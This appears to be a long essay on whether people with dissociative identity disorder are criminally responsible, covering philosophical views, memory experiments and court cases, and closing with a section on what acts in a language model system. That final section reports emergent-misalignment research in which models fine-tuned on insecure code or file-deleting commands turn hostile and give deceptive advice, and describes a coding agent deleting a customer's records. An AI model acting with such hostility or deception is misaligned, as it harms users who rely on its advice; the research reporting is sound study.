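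However, much of the disagreement is hidden by an ambiguity in "could control". The man whose drug leaves only anger could lower his fist in the sense that his arm works normally and nobody is forcing it. Saks would say that he could not control himself in the sense that matters, because nothing that might have led him to stop was available to him. Behnke and Sinnott-Armstrong may agree with her about him, since someone who cannot be moved by any reason to stop seems to lack control. If so, the dispute is about whether alters are like him, and an alter who waits for an empty corridor before taking a baby has shown that she can hold back when she has a reason to.

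### Deluded about who she is

Kennett and Matthews (2002), in *Identity, control and responsibility*, agree that a patient with DID is one person but draw the opposite conclusion about blame. They argue that she cannot be responsible for her actions if the usual features of the condition are present, because this very serious mental disorder deludes her and deprives her of the autonomy and self-control that responsible agency requires. They expect the test proposed by Behnke and Sinnott-Armstrong to cause injustice.

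Both sides accept that a delusion can excuse a person's act. Behnke and Sinnott-Armstrong look for a delusion such as a false belief that a baby is in danger, while Kennett and Matthews think the disorder itself deludes the patient. Matthews holds that a patient in an alter state is wrong about who she is and has also lost control of what she is doing.

Someone who is mistaken about her identity can still know that an act is wrong. A woman who mistakenly believes she is called Jennifer may still know that drunk driving is illegal and dangerous, in which case the M'Naghten rule would give her no excuse. Kennett and Matthews therefore need to show that the mistake affects her control over what she does.

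Self-control usually relies on decisions made earlier. Suppose a woman resolves on Monday never to drink before driving. On Friday she wants a drink, remembers the resolution and orders lemonade. If she has switched to another identity by Friday, she may not remember the resolution, or she may think that someone else made it and see no reason to keep it. She can still decide whether to lift the glass, but she has lost an ordinary way of controlling her behaviour. This is why continuity over time matters to responsibility, even if it is not what makes her one person.

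Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke would hold a man with severe manic depression responsible even without such continuity, so their example counts against requiring it. Kennett and Matthews could reply that severe mania should sometimes excuse. That may be right, but probably because the man was out of touch with reality or unable to restrain himself at the time, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke would consider that anyway.

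A person also needs very little continuity to avoid committing many crimes. Dea Wheaton needed only to know that the cash in the saloon's till was not hers and to be able to refrain from taking it. She did not need a life plan or a resolution from the previous week. The law requires even an impulsive man who never keeps a resolution to refrain from stealing.

The argument is stronger for crimes that grow out of a habit or a long conflict, where most people take precautions against offending. Someone with a violent temper can avoid certain bars, stop drinking or ask a friend to take him home. A patient whose plans lapse whenever she switches can take fewer of these precautions. This may justify blaming her less, but Kennett and Matthews claim that she is not responsible at all.

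Saks would convict Marie Moore because Marie acquiesced in the abuse. But Kennett and Matthews would have to excuse her if she really had the disorder with its usual features, since their argument doesn't depend on finding an innocent alter. They could avoid this only by showing that her disorder was unusual, perhaps because she had kept more awareness and control than most patients.

### A capacity that survives

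Maiese (2017), in *Dissociative Identity Disorder, Ambivalence, and Responsibility*, defends a position between these two. She also believes that the patient is one person, but one who has "delusions of disownership", in which she takes her own thoughts and actions to be someone else's. Maiese thinks the cause is extreme ambivalence. The patient has deep needs and desires that conflict, and she forms alters to cope without giving up any of those needs or desires.

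Most people who wanted both to stay with a violent partner and to leave would feel a painful conflict. They might eventually choose, or at least admit that they want both. A patient might instead have one alter who is devoted to the partner and another who hates him. Neither alter has to face the conflict, but the patient loses the chance to resolve it.

This explanation weakens Saks's claim that a crime committed by one alter may not represent the person. If Maiese is right, the alter's anger is one of the patient's own deep-seated impulses, which she disowns because she cannot reconcile it with her other impulses. The crime would then be hers, just as an angry letter written by an ambivalent person is her own even if she would have torn it up on another day.

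Maiese concludes that the disorder erodes the patient's ability to exercise autonomous agency but preserves the underlying capacity for it. The patient is roughly like a good swimmer who panics in cold water. The swimmer still has the capacity to swim, which she would lose if she were paralysed, but she cannot use it well at that moment. Maiese therefore considers the patient "weakly responsible" for her wrongful acts. The patient does not meet the ordinary requirements for responsible agency, but she differs from someone who never had the capacity for autonomous agency.

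Weak responsibility may describe many patients better than full responsibility or complete innocence, but it is harder to use in a criminal trial, where the jury must convict or acquit. A judge could give a lighter sentence, or the law could treat weak responsibility like diminished capacity and allow a conviction for a less serious crime. Neither option settles the moral question of whether a patient who barely exercised her capacity for control should be convicted at all.

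### Impaired consciousness

The legal scholar Robert Schopp argues that DID can impair consciousness in a way that makes a defendant's conduct fail the voluntary-act requirement. If he is right, a court would ask whether her conduct was the kind of act for which the law can hold anyone responsible, and would not need to decide whether she was insane or how many persons she is.

Sleepwalkers have some awareness, since they have goals of a sort and adjust their movements to reach them. On Schopp's account, they lack the ordinary awareness that lets people draw on the full range of their beliefs and desires when deciding what to do. Someone who is fully awake and thinks of walking out into the snow will normally remember that it is cold and that she has no shoes on. A sleepwalker may walk out without either thought occurring to her.

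Schopp thinks dissociation can have a similar effect. While Grimsley was in the Jennifer state, she may have been unable to draw on beliefs and wishes that would normally have kept her from driving. In *State v. Grimsley*, Black treated consciousness as something Jennifer either had or lacked. Schopp thinks Black should also have asked whether Grimsley's consciousness was so restricted that she could not make the decision as she ordinarily would.

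Schopp's approach gives Saks's second premise the explanation it needed. Division excuses because it keeps a person's reasons from influencing her plans, which may happen even to someone who can walk, talk and drive. The approach also matters to defendants, because the prosecution has to prove a voluntary act, whereas Denny-Shaffer had to prove her own insanity. An insanity acquittal often leads to a secure hospital, while a defendant who performed no voluntary act has committed no crime and would ordinarily go free. If she is likely to switch again, the public may need protection that this defence does not provide.

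Schopp's approach also faces a problem of degree. Nobody draws on everything they believe and want before acting, and people who are tired, drunk or absorbed in a task draw on much less than usual, so Schopp needs to say which missing beliefs matter. Whether Grimsley could remember a dentist's appointment while she was Jennifer has no bearing on her drunk driving, but whether she could remember that alcohol makes driving dangerous clearly does. An alter who knew of this danger and drove anyway had access to the most important reason against driving, which makes her much harder to compare to a sleepwalker.

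### Dreams and drunkenness

Braude's comparison with dreaming separates being the person who did something from being to blame for it, two meanings of responsibility that the other arguments tend to conflate. If a man dreams that he murders his neighbour, the dream is certainly his. Yet nobody would blame him for it as they would for an attack he carried out while awake, because he could neither control what he did in the dream nor judge whether it was right. The example supports Braude's view that blame depends on control and judgement, not on identity.

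Braude thinks the man is still responsible for his dream in another sense. It came from his own mind, and if he has it every night, he may have good reason to find out why he is so angry with his neighbour. Similarly, Robin might have to acknowledge Jennifer as part of her own life and seek treatment, even if she did not deserve punishment for anything Jennifer did. A therapist could then ask a patient to take responsibility for her alters without implying that a court should convict her.

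He also distinguishes a patient's control over switching from an alter's control over her own behaviour. Grimsley could not have prevented the bad news that she says caused her to switch, but she may still have been able to choose not to drive afterwards. A patient who deliberately brought on a fearless alter before a robbery could be to blame for the switch even if she had little control afterwards. Her later amnesia would matter much less than either kind of control.

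In *Constructing Persons*, a commentary on Matthews, Clark (2003) considers someone with DID no less responsible than a drunkard. Drunkenness also changes people's character and leaves gaps in their memory, and courts rarely accept it as an excuse, partly because the drinker usually chose to drink. Most people with DID do not choose to switch identities, so if they are as responsible as a drunkard, it must be because of what they can still control after the switch.

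### Successive selves

Jennifer Radden's book *Divided Minds and Successive Selves* is relevant later in a case, when the state punishes someone whose character differs from the offender's. A reviewer in Metapsychology found no simple overall thesis in the book. Its title refers to the idea that one life may contain several selves in turn, each with its own aims and character. Someone who believes that each patient is one person can still call a distinct stage of her life a "self".

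Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke would still convict Joe, a converted heroin addict, of his old crimes, because he could have controlled himself when he committed them. His change of character doesn't affect his guilt, but they accept that it might lead a court to reduce or commute his sentence.

A defendant with DID has a weaker claim than Joe to the same leniency. Joe's addicted self is gone, and his conversion gives some assurance that he will not offend again. Alters usually alternate, so the one who committed the crime may return. The term "successive selves" fits Joe better than Robin and Jennifer, unless treatment has ended the switching.

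Punishment may also deter an alter. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke argue that a person can fear future punishment even if she knows that her personality will be different by then. An alter who expects to be in control for part of a prison sentence has a reason to avoid it. But if she believes that the host will serve the whole sentence, the threat may not worry her.

### One careful thief

The disagreements are clearest when a crime takes both planning and restraint. Ruth is an imaginary bookkeeper with DID. Over three weeks, while she is in a state she calls Nell, she copies the key to her employer's safe, finds out when the building is empty and steals $20,000. As Nell, she knows this is theft and has no delusions about the money. In her usual state, she would have refused to take any of the money, and she reports no memory of the plan.

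| Position | What decides the case | Result for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke | Whether she was sane and in control when she stole the money | Responsible |
| Saks's argument from dissociation | Whether the rest of her character could influence the decision | Excused if her honesty was walled off |
| Schopp | Whether her consciousness was too impaired for a voluntary act | No crime if she could not draw on her ordinary beliefs and desires |
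| Kennett and Matthews | Whether she has the usual features of DID | Not responsible |
| Maiese | Whether she kept the capacity for autonomy | Weakly responsible |
| Braude | Whether she could control and judge her conduct as Nell | Probably responsible for the theft, though not for the switch |

Ruth's planning counts heavily against her on the first and last of these views. For three weeks she waited, kept quiet and adjusted her behaviour to avoid being caught. Saks and Schopp can reply that this shows she could control herself to carry out the theft, but not that she could have drawn on her honesty to give it up. Kennett and Matthews can add that she did not recognise her commitment to honesty as her own when she made the plan.

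Ruth may be responsible for the act even though she would have refused to do it in another state. Many people do things when drunk, jealous or short of money that they would refuse to do at other times, and the law holds them responsible. To show that Ruth is not responsible, Saks needs evidence that Ruth's unwillingness could not affect what she did as Nell.

Suppose that, as Nell, she put the copied key in an envelope with a confession, kept it for two days and then burned the letter. This would suggest that she wanted to be honest but overcame the impulse, as an ordinary thief might. The arguments of Saks and Schopp would then not fit the facts of her case, and Maiese's claim that the capacity for autonomy survives would look more plausible. Kennett and Matthews could still excuse her if she thought of the honest impulse as Ruth's rather than her own, but many people feel that temptation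 and conscience come from outside themselves and are still responsible for choosing between them.

If there was no such hesitation, the evidence would fit two explanations. Nell may have been unable to draw on Ruth's scruples, or she may have known about them and not cared, as Kirby's psychiatrist said of the personality that committed the frauds. If indifference alone excused her, it would also excuse many thieves who feel no guilt and do not have DID. Saks and Schopp therefore need to show that a barrier in Ruth's mind kept Nell from drawing on those scruples, and they cannot show this from Ruth's conduct during the theft alone.

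## What alters can remember and how courts question them

To find out whether Ruth could have drawn on her honesty while she was Nell, an investigator would have to ask her. She would answer months after the theft, as either Ruth or Nell, knowing that the investigator's report might decide whether she goes to prison. Her answers could be evidence of what she knows now, what she knew during the theft, or what she believes in general. Only what she knew during the theft bears directly on her guilt, and that is the hardest of the three to establish by asking.

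### What an answer is evidence of

If an alter tells an expert that assault is wrong, Saks points out, her answer does not show that she knew an assault was happening. Saks compares her to a sleepwalker questioned after he wakes. He will say that it is wrong to hit his wife, and he believed this when he went to bed, but he did not know that he was hitting her.

Experts in real cases have often reported general beliefs of this kind. *Crime and Multiple Personality Disorder* (Perr, 1991) describes State v. Badger, a 1988 New Jersey case about an attempted burglary. A psychiatrist found that two of the defendant's alters, Christopher and Philip, both knew right from wrong. Christopher, the dominant one, denied knowing about the burglary, while Philip could describe it readily. The finding about right and wrong gave the court no evidence of who had been aware of the burglary. Philip's description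 was better evidence, because he most likely knew the details from having been aware of them at the time.

Even a perfect test of what a host or alter remembers today could not reliably show what she knew during the crime. A host who was absent may have learned the details from her lawyer, and a host who watched all of it may have forgotten. Psychologists have not found a perfect test, but they have tried to find out whether alters know more than they report.

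### Memory experiments

Experimenters test the amnesia that patients report by giving one identity something to learn, asking the patient to switch, and then testing an identity that reports no memory of the learning.

*Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally, 2012) describes several experiments testing whether one identity can remember what another learned. In one, patients learned a list of words, switched to an identity that reported amnesia for it, and learned a second list drawn from the same categories. When the second identity tried to recall its own list, it also produced words from the first. Two hours later, it recognised words from the first list among new ones. Another research group replicated the result with different patients. Unpleasant words also transferred between identities, which is hard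 to reconcile with the theory that the amnesia exists to block painful memories.

Clinicians can reply that a patient has no reason to block out a list of words, and that her amnesia is for events in her own life. Two case studies seemed to support them. In one, the host identity of a 31-year-old patient reported no memories of abuse, while a nine-year-old identity reported abuse but nothing from recent years. Huntjens and colleagues object that a patient who doesn't mention a memory may still be able to recall it, so they designed a test that did not depend on what patients chose to report.

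Eleven women with DID each selected two identities, one aware of a traumatic past and one that reported no memory of it. Both identities answered 20 personal questions, on topics such as a best friend, a favourite food and a hobby. Two weeks later the amnesic identity learned three target words, such as "pancakes", that were unrelated to either identity. She then saw words on a screen and had 800 milliseconds to press "yes" for a target or "no" for any other word. Some of the other words were her own answers to the questions, some were the other identity's answers, and most were irrelevant.

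People are slower to press "no" for a word that means something to them, because they recognise it and have to hold back a "yes". If the amnesic identity really had no access to the other identity's answers, she should have rejected them as quickly as irrelevant words. The experimenters also tested 27 healthy women and 23 amateur actors. The actors had watched a documentary about a patient, invented two identities and practised switching for a week. The experimenters told them to hide any recognition of the other identity's details. These were the average response times in milliseconds:

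| Group | Irrelevant words | Other identity's details | Own details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (9) | 461.5 | 487.4 | 491.1 |
| Healthy controls (27) | 448.8 | 451.9 | 480.4 |
| Actors simulating DID (23) | 470.7 | 496.5 | 525.1 |

The patients slowed down by about 26 milliseconds for details they said they did not know, almost as much as for their own. The healthy controls barely slowed down for the "other identity" words, which were irrelevant to them because they had no second identity. The actors slowed down as much as the patients, although they were trying not to.

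The result is good evidence that the information had crossed between identities, but it does not show that the patients were lying. A week before the test, the amnesic identities had rated the words' personal relevance from 1 to 9. They gave their own details an average of 7.6 and the other identity's details 3.7, not significantly different from the 2.6 for irrelevant words. Huntjens and colleagues concluded that psychiatrists should keep amnesia in the definition of DID but describe it as something the patient experiences, not as a proven inability to remember.

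The sample was only nine patients, because one of the original eleven found switching on demand too strenuous and another turned out not to report amnesia. All nine could switch when asked, which many patients may be unable to do. They had been in treatment for DID for almost nine years on average. In that time an identity could have learned facts about another, such as her favourite food, from a therapist or a diary, so recognising the word "painting" does not prove that an identity remembered painting.

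Later work is less favourable to the sceptics. *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory* (Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues, 2021) found that patients were worse at recognising material learned in another identity than material learned in the same one, and more reluctant to say they had seen it before. Their scores were close to those of ordinary people who had seen only one of the two sets of material, as would be expected if the amnesia were real. But people told to simulate amnesia produced the same pattern, so the test cannot distinguish real amnesia from pretence.

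An experiment by Ardon, van Dyck and colleagues suggests how both kinds of result could be correct. Twelve patients saw words, each with an instruction to remember or forget it, and then switched to an "amnesic" state. Their deliberate recall was worse after the switch, and they selectively forgot the words they had been told to forget. Implicit memory, which influences what people do without their trying to remember, was fully preserved. A patient might fail to recall the word "hammer" and still be quicker to complete it when shown a few of its letters.

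### Knowing something and sincerely denying it

An alter may therefore have information that she honestly says she lacks. It may affect her behaviour without her being aware of it, as the response times suggest, or she may be aware of it but not experience it as her own memory. Marsh and colleagues found that patients were less likely to relive events that another identity had experienced, but that knowing about those events did not differ between identities. Similarly, someone who knows from photographs that they attended a wedding at the age of three can truthfully say that they don't remember it, but not that they know nothing about it. An alter asked "Do you remember the robbery?" may say no for the same reason.

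Beahrs offers a more suspicious explanation, comparing the disorder to the behaviour of a beaten subordinate who pleads illness to avoid further punishment. He argues that such a deception works best when the person fully experiences it, so the patient deceives herself as well as everyone else. This explanation fits the sociocognitive account of DID, but the experiments do not establish it, because slower responses to a familiar word would look the same whether or not the patient had a motive for her amnesia.

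These findings would not support a prosecutor's argument that a host must have known what her alter was doing. The experiments test what transfers between identities after a switch, whereas the host test depends on what the host was aware of while another alter was acting. Robin Grimsley might have acquired Jennifer's memory of the drive without being aware of anything during it, or she might have been aware of the drive and forgotten it afterwards.

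A concealed information test on Grimsley would have similar limits. Police could show her details of the journey that only the driver should know, mixed with invented ones. If she responded more slowly to the true details, that would suggest her brain had stored information about the drive. Nobody disputes this, since her brain steered the car. The test would not show whether Robin was aware of the drive at the time. It would also be useless for any detail she had read in the charge or heard from her lawyer.

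The findings weaken the position of defendants like Dea Wheaton. When the main evidence that a host was absent is her later report that she remembers nothing, the experiments give a court good reason to want other evidence, even if it believes she is sincere.

### Alters that appear during interviews

An interviewer may also help to create the alter he is questioning. The best-known example is Kenneth Bianchi. Police arrested him in January 1979 for murdering two women in Bellingham, Washington, and then connected him to the "Hillside Strangler" murders in Los Angeles. Bianchi said he could not remember the killings. The psychologist John Watkins hypnotised him and asked to speak to another part of him, if there was one. A personality called Steve answered, expressed contempt for Bianchi and boasted about the murders.

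Martin Orne, a psychiatrist who studied hypnosis, tested whether Bianchi was responding to hints. Before hypnotising him, Orne remarked that real patients usually have more than two personalities. A third personality, called Billy, soon appeared. Investigators also found that "Steve Walker" was the name of a real student whose academic records Bianchi had obtained by fraud. Bianchi gave up his insanity defence, pleaded guilty and agreed to testify against his cousin, Angelo Buono.

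Orne's test is strong evidence that Billy was a response to a suggestion, and Watkins's invitation to another part of Ken was also a suggestion. The test does not prove that Bianchi had no dissociative disorder, because patients with such a disorder may also be suggestible. Watkins continued to defend the diagnosis. Perr notes that Orne raised the possibility that Bianchi had the disorder and was also consciously manipulating his examiners, and thinks the case cast doubt on whether forensic experts could offer opinions with the certainty that courts require. Beahrs adds that both sides tacitly assumed that a genuine diagnosis would make Bianchi innocent, an assumption that appeal courts have not accepted.

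Bianchi faced a possible death sentence, so he had an unusually strong motive to follow a hint, but ordinary people follow such hints too. In 1985 Nicholas Spanos and colleagues asked students to play the part of an accused murderer and gave some of them an interview modelled on Watkins's. Most of those students produced a second personality with its own name. The experiment shows that people can tell from the interview what is expected of them and need no special knowledge to supply it. It does not show that the interview gives anyone a lasting disorder, because the students were acting. Beahrs likewise warns that interview styles often used to uncover the disorder steer naive subjects towards a dissociative pattern.

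Claims of amnesia are also common among people accused of serious crimes. Beahrs cites surveys in which 40 to 70 per cent of homicide defendants said they could not remember the killing, and he wrote in 1994 that no method could reliably distinguish real amnesia from faked amnesia. A defendant's statements are therefore stronger evidence if she made them before anyone mentioned alters, and a diagnosis is stronger evidence if it predates the crime than if an expert made it while preparing her defence.

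### Mr. A, whose diagnosis came first

Perr examined a man he calls Mr. A, whose case shows how much an old diagnosis can settle. Mr. A's girlfriend disappeared in August 1985, and over eight days parts of her body turned up in plastic bags in a county park system. The defence attributed the killing to an alter called Billy Ray. The prosecutor asked Perr to review that claim, and Perr expected to worry about malingering.

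The records made it unlikely that Mr. A was pretending. He had been in hospital at least 17 times since 1975, and doctors had diagnosed multiple personality about ten years before the killing. A friend had seen him as Billy Ray at least nine times. His former wife traced Billy Ray back to 1968 and had found a note from May 1983 that alternated between neatly printed requests for a doctor's help and threats, in a large scrawl, against the man making the requests.

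Mr. A's own answers added much less. He told Perr that Billy Ray was possibly responsible, and later said, "From what I've been told, Billy Ray has done the killing." His belief came from other people, so it was not independent evidence of who had been in control. The interviews found no sign of mental illness, but they took place about 11 months after the killing, so this was little evidence of his state at the time.

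It was harder to explain why Mr. A told a neighbour on 25 August that he had spoken to his girlfriend two days earlier, when the first part of her body had been found on 21 August. If he was speaking as the host, he may have known more than he admitted and been covering it up. Perr recognised that Mr. A might have used the idea of multiple personality to explain away some of his actions.

Perr nevertheless agreed with the defence expert, and in November 1986 a judge found Mr. A not guilty by reason of insanity. Hospital staff then observed him for about four years and reported behaviour consistent with the disorder and no sign of malingering. Their reports support the diagnosis but not all of Perr's original conclusion that the host in such a condition cannot fully know right from wrong or the nature of the act. That conclusion assumes that criminal responsibility depends on what the host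 knows. After reading Grimsley and the decisions that followed it, Perr wrote that in a similar case he would present the same clinical findings but call the disorder a questionable basis for an acquittal.

### Janice Orndorff, whose diagnosis came after the verdict

Janice Orndorff's alters were first reported after a Virginia jury convicted her of murder. Nakic and Thomas (2012), in *Dissociative Identity Disorder in the Courtroom*, recount that she phoned the emergency services on the night of 20 March 2000 and said she had shot her husband in self-defence. Police found him on the kitchen floor with five gunshot wounds, a knife in one hand and a baseball bat in the other. Two mental health professionals examined her before the trial and found that she tended to dissociate but had no disorder that would support an insanity defence. She told the jury that she had amnesia for the period after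 the shooting.

Her mental state deteriorated in jail, and the judge sent her to a state hospital for eight months before sentencing. There, a growing number of alters appeared to professionals. Specialists in DID diagnosed the disorder, but other clinicians disagreed, including some who had observed her throughout her stay. Her lawyers asked for a new trial to argue that she had been insane when she fired.

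The evidence against Orndorff was unusually direct. According to a cellmate, Orndorff said she was manipulating the doctors. She had also tried to bribe a witness to say that her husband had abused her, and forensic experts testified that someone had rearranged the scene of the shooting. The judge noticed that her behaviour in court alternated between normal and bizarre depending on how well the hearing seemed to be going. The jury, which heard about the diagnosis at sentencing, gave her 35 years in all.

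In 2006 the Virginia Supreme Court held that the trial judge had been wrong to infer what a new jury would decide from the severity of the first jury's sentence, and told him to assess the new evidence himself. He found it too weak to justify another trial. He cited the lack of evidence of childhood trauma, which the defence's own experts considered necessary for the disorder, and the fact that the defendant had first claimed self-defence, then amnesia, then insanity. He also ruled that the diagnosis would not be enough for an acquittal, because nothing showed that the disorder had made her legally insane. The Supreme Court agreed in 2010, without deciding whether a defendant with DID could ever plead insanity.

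Orndorff's emergency call deserves more weight than anything her alters said in hospital. The caller knew that she had shot her husband and gave a reason that would have justified it. Under the alter-in-control test, that understanding is enough for guilt even if an alter was speaking. A defender could argue that one was, since the dispatcher heard her change between calm and agitated.

The 2010 judgment made the law less clear by faulting the defence expert for failing to support his opinion that Orndorff could not control or restrain her alters. Nakic and Thomas observe that this implies another test, of whether the host could have stopped the alter who acted. Memory experiments don't help answer that question, because someone can know about an act and still be unable to prevent it.

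### Why courts excluded the experts in Greene and Lockhart

William Greene's case raised all of these problems. While he was in prison for an earlier sexual offence, a psychotherapist treated him with hypnosis for the voices he heard, and 24 identities emerged. A private specialist confirmed the diagnosis of DID. After his release he kept seeing the therapist. In April 1994 she visited his home, fearing he might need to go to hospital, and he sexually assaulted her, tied her up and drove off in her car. Greene blamed Tyrone, an alter he described as a child too young to understand right and wrong. The trial judge excluded all evidence about the disorder, and a jury convicted him.

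In *State v. Greene* (1999), the Washington Supreme Court accepted that most of the relevant scientific community recognised DID as a diagnosis. It still upheld the exclusion of the expert evidence, because such evidence has to help the jury and the court thought nobody could reliably connect Greene's symptoms to his sanity during the assault. The defence expert, Robert Olsen, was willing to assess individual alters but not Greene as a whole, because he was "not sure who Mr. Greene is". The prosecution's expert, Gregg Gagliardi, had refused to give an opinion on Dea Wheaton. He explained that information may leak between alters and that one alter may control or watch another, but that evaluators cannot tell how this worked in a particular person at the time of a crime.

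Gagliardi's point is a good reason to doubt claims about what the host knew, but a weaker reason to exclude all the experts. The court said that the value of their evidence depended on whose mind the law should examine, then declined to decide that question, so no expert could meet its requirement. If it had adopted the alter-in-control test, Olsen's opinion on Tyrone would have been relevant, whatever its quality.

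The judges also mentioned a report that accused Greene of feigning the disorder. The report quoted an earlier prison psychologist who had warned that he might be "grooming his female therapist for subsequent victimization". The court assumed for the purposes of the appeal that the diagnosis was correct, so this suspicion was not its reason for excluding the evidence.

A federal appeal court rejected part of the exclusion in *Greene v. Lambert* (Graber, 2002), affirming an order that set Greene's conviction aside. The state courts had barred Greene from describing his own state of mind and the therapist from saying which alters she believed she had met during the assault. Writing for the appeal court, Graber held that this violated Greene's constitutional right to present a defence. She relied on *Rock v. Arkansas*, in which the US Supreme Court had rejected a blanket ban on testimony from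 defendants whose memories had been refreshed by hypnosis, partly because cross-examination could expose inconsistencies. She stressed that her decision was narrow and that the court was not holding that Greene should win or that the Constitution requires expert evidence on DID.

Greene's therapist had treated him for more than two years and used techniques from his therapy to talk to his alters during the attack. She was prepared to testify that Tyrone was mainly in control and that strong amnesic barriers separated him from the others, although she thought the host, Bill, was present too. She could give first-hand evidence of what Greene said and did, but her belief about the barriers was an interpretation by someone who had helped to bring the alters out under hypnosis. A jury could therefore believe her full account of the assault and still doubt her claims about Bill's memory.

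Greene received his second trial in 2003, and this time the jury heard the defence in full. According to HeraldNet's *Greene weeps over life term in prison* (2003), the trial lasted five weeks and the jury found that he had acted knowingly and intentionally. The judge again sentenced him to life without release. Schindler (2006) affirmed the judgment on appeal in *State v. Greene*. The 1999 ruling on experts has remained influential. In *State v. Lidel*, another Washington trial judge excluded a psychiatric witness's diagnosis of DID as unhelpful. The defendant, who also received a mandatory life sentence, argued to the Washington Court of Appeals that the exclusion violated her right to present a defence.

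Carl Lockhart's case in West Virginia is often misleadingly described as a second rejection of the diagnosis. A jury convicted Lockhart of first-degree sexual assault, burglary and other offences. Two experts had examined him and agreed that he was fit to stand trial. According to the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals (1997) in his first appeal, Dr Coffey concluded that DID made him not criminally responsible for the assault, while the psychiatrist Mario Schwabe thought that any other personalities made no difference. The trial court kept Coffey's evidence from the jury.

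The dispute returned to the appeal court after a further order in December 1998. Farrell's *Dissociative identity disorder: No excuse for criminal activity* says that the court found the diagnosis speculative and too unreliable to use as evidence. But Davis (2000), in *State v. Lockhart*, held as a rule for later cases that expert testimony on DID "may be admissible" in support of an insanity defence and that judges must decide case by case. Lockhart lost because of the evidence offered for him, so the decision does not prevent a better-documented defendant, such as Mr. A, from presenting evidence of the disorder to a West Virginia jury.

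### Alters as witnesses

Courts have sometimes let alters speak for themselves. The judge in Badger had to consider what would happen if the defendant switched between Christopher and Philip during his trial. Christopher did not remember the burglary, so he could not help his lawyer with it, and Philip might not know what had been said in court. The judge concluded that the lawyer could tell whichever alter appeared what had happened so far. The court held that Badger was fit to stand trial because New Jersey did not let amnesia for a crime prevent a prosecution and each alter was competent when in control.

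Alters have been more prominent as witnesses for the prosecution. In 1990 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Mark Peterson with sexually assaulting a woman with multiple personality disorder, whom reporters called Sarah. State law made it a crime to have sex with someone whose mental illness left her unable to judge what she was doing, if the defendant knew of the illness. The prosecution said Peterson had called up Jennifer, a young and fun-loving alter, to have sex with her. Judge Robert Hawley had each alter who testified take a separate oath, and Jennifer described what had happened in Peterson's car.

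The jury convicted Peterson in November 1990, but Hawley set the verdict aside the following month because the defence's own psychiatrist had not been allowed to examine Sarah. Prosecutors decided not to put her through a second trial, so the case produced no appeal ruling on whether alters can be separate witnesses. The separate oaths do not show that the court thought the alters were separate people. If Jennifer had lied under oath, the state could have prosecuted only Sarah.

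In Sydney in 2019, Jeni Haynes gave evidence against her father, Richard Haynes, who had abused her throughout her childhood. The court let her testify through her alters, beginning with Symphony, a four-year-old girl. Soon after the testimony started, her father changed his plea to guilty, and Judge Sarah Huggett sentenced him to 45 years in prison. News reports credited the conviction to the alters' testimony, which may well have prompted the plea. But because he pleaded guilty, the judge never had to rule on how reliable Symphony's memories were or whether her testimony differed from what Jeni Haynes could have said in her own name.

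Both women's alters described events they said they had been present for. Jennifer did not have to say what Sarah knew, and Symphony did not have to describe another alter's act. A defendant's host is a much weaker witness. If she says she was absent, she cannot describe what the alter in control was thinking, and if she can describe it, her claim to have been absent becomes harder to believe.

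## Which part of a language model system performs an action

When a court tries a patient with DID, everyone agrees which body committed the crime, and the dispute is about the mind that was in control. A language model has no single body, because the same model can run on many machines at once, in thousands of unconnected conversations. This makes it harder even to identify what acted.

Suppose a software company uses a language model as a coding agent that can run commands on the company's computers. On Monday an engineer asks it to clear out old test accounts. It mistakes a real customer's account for a test account and deletes the customer's records. On Tuesday a manager asks the same model, now working as a chat assistant, "Why did you delete those records?" The assistant has no log of Monday's session. The manager's "you" could refer to several things, and on some readings the chat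 assistant did not delete anything.

### How the deletion happened

The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that define the model. They normally stay fixed while people use the model, and every copy has the same ones, so the weights in use on Monday and Tuesday are identical.

The context is the text the model uses to produce a reply. On Monday it included the company's instructions, the engineer's request, a list of accounts and the results of earlier commands. The model processes this text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. The system picks a likely token, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation until the context contains a complete command to delete the customer's records. Ordinary software then runs the command.

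An instance is the model as it runs on one conversation or task. Monday's session was one instance and Tuesday's chat is another. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that instances serving different users at the same time have no access to one another's memories. Some products carry notes from one conversation to the next, but in this example Tuesday's assistant has no information about the deletion beyond what the manager's question implies.

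A persona is the character that the model displays in a given context, including its typical traits and values. The company may have told the coding agent to be brisk and independent, and the chat assistant to be warm and cautious. Whether this gives them different personas depends on where personas come from.

### How a model acquires a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation based on the two main phases of training. In the first, pre-training, a model learns to predict how documents continue. In one of their examples, a model at this stage completes a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference and David, who secretly wants the same job, writes a lukewarm one. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to represent what Linda and David each want and know. It learns to do this for a huge range of real and fictional characters.

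The second phase, post-training, rewards helpful and accurate replies. This develops one of these characters, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. On this account, the model is like an author, and a user is mostly talking to a character the author has developed in unusual detail.

The theory explains some otherwise puzzling experiments. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it began to express hostility to humans and give deceptive advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not. Marks and colleagues suggest that training favours the kind of character that would have produced the examples. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's code is probably malicious, so the Assistant becomes more malicious in general. The broad hostility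 does not appear if the training examples include a request for insecure code, because a character who writes it is then just following instructions.

Beckmann and Butlin describe another case that is closer to Monday's deletion. Researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that forcibly deletes files. When they then asked the model whom it would like to invite to dinner, it named Hitler. If Monday's deletion came from a fault of this kind rather than a simple mistake, the fault might also affect Tuesday's chat assistant.

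Researchers can partly locate these characters inside a model. At each step the model represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Chen and colleagues prompted a model to show a trait, such as malice, and also to suppress it, then compared the numbers from the two cases. The difference gives a direction in the space, called a persona vector. Moving the model's internal state along this direction makes its replies more malicious, and moving it the opposite way makes them less so. Training on insecure code moves the model in the same direction, which is how narrow training can shift the whole character.

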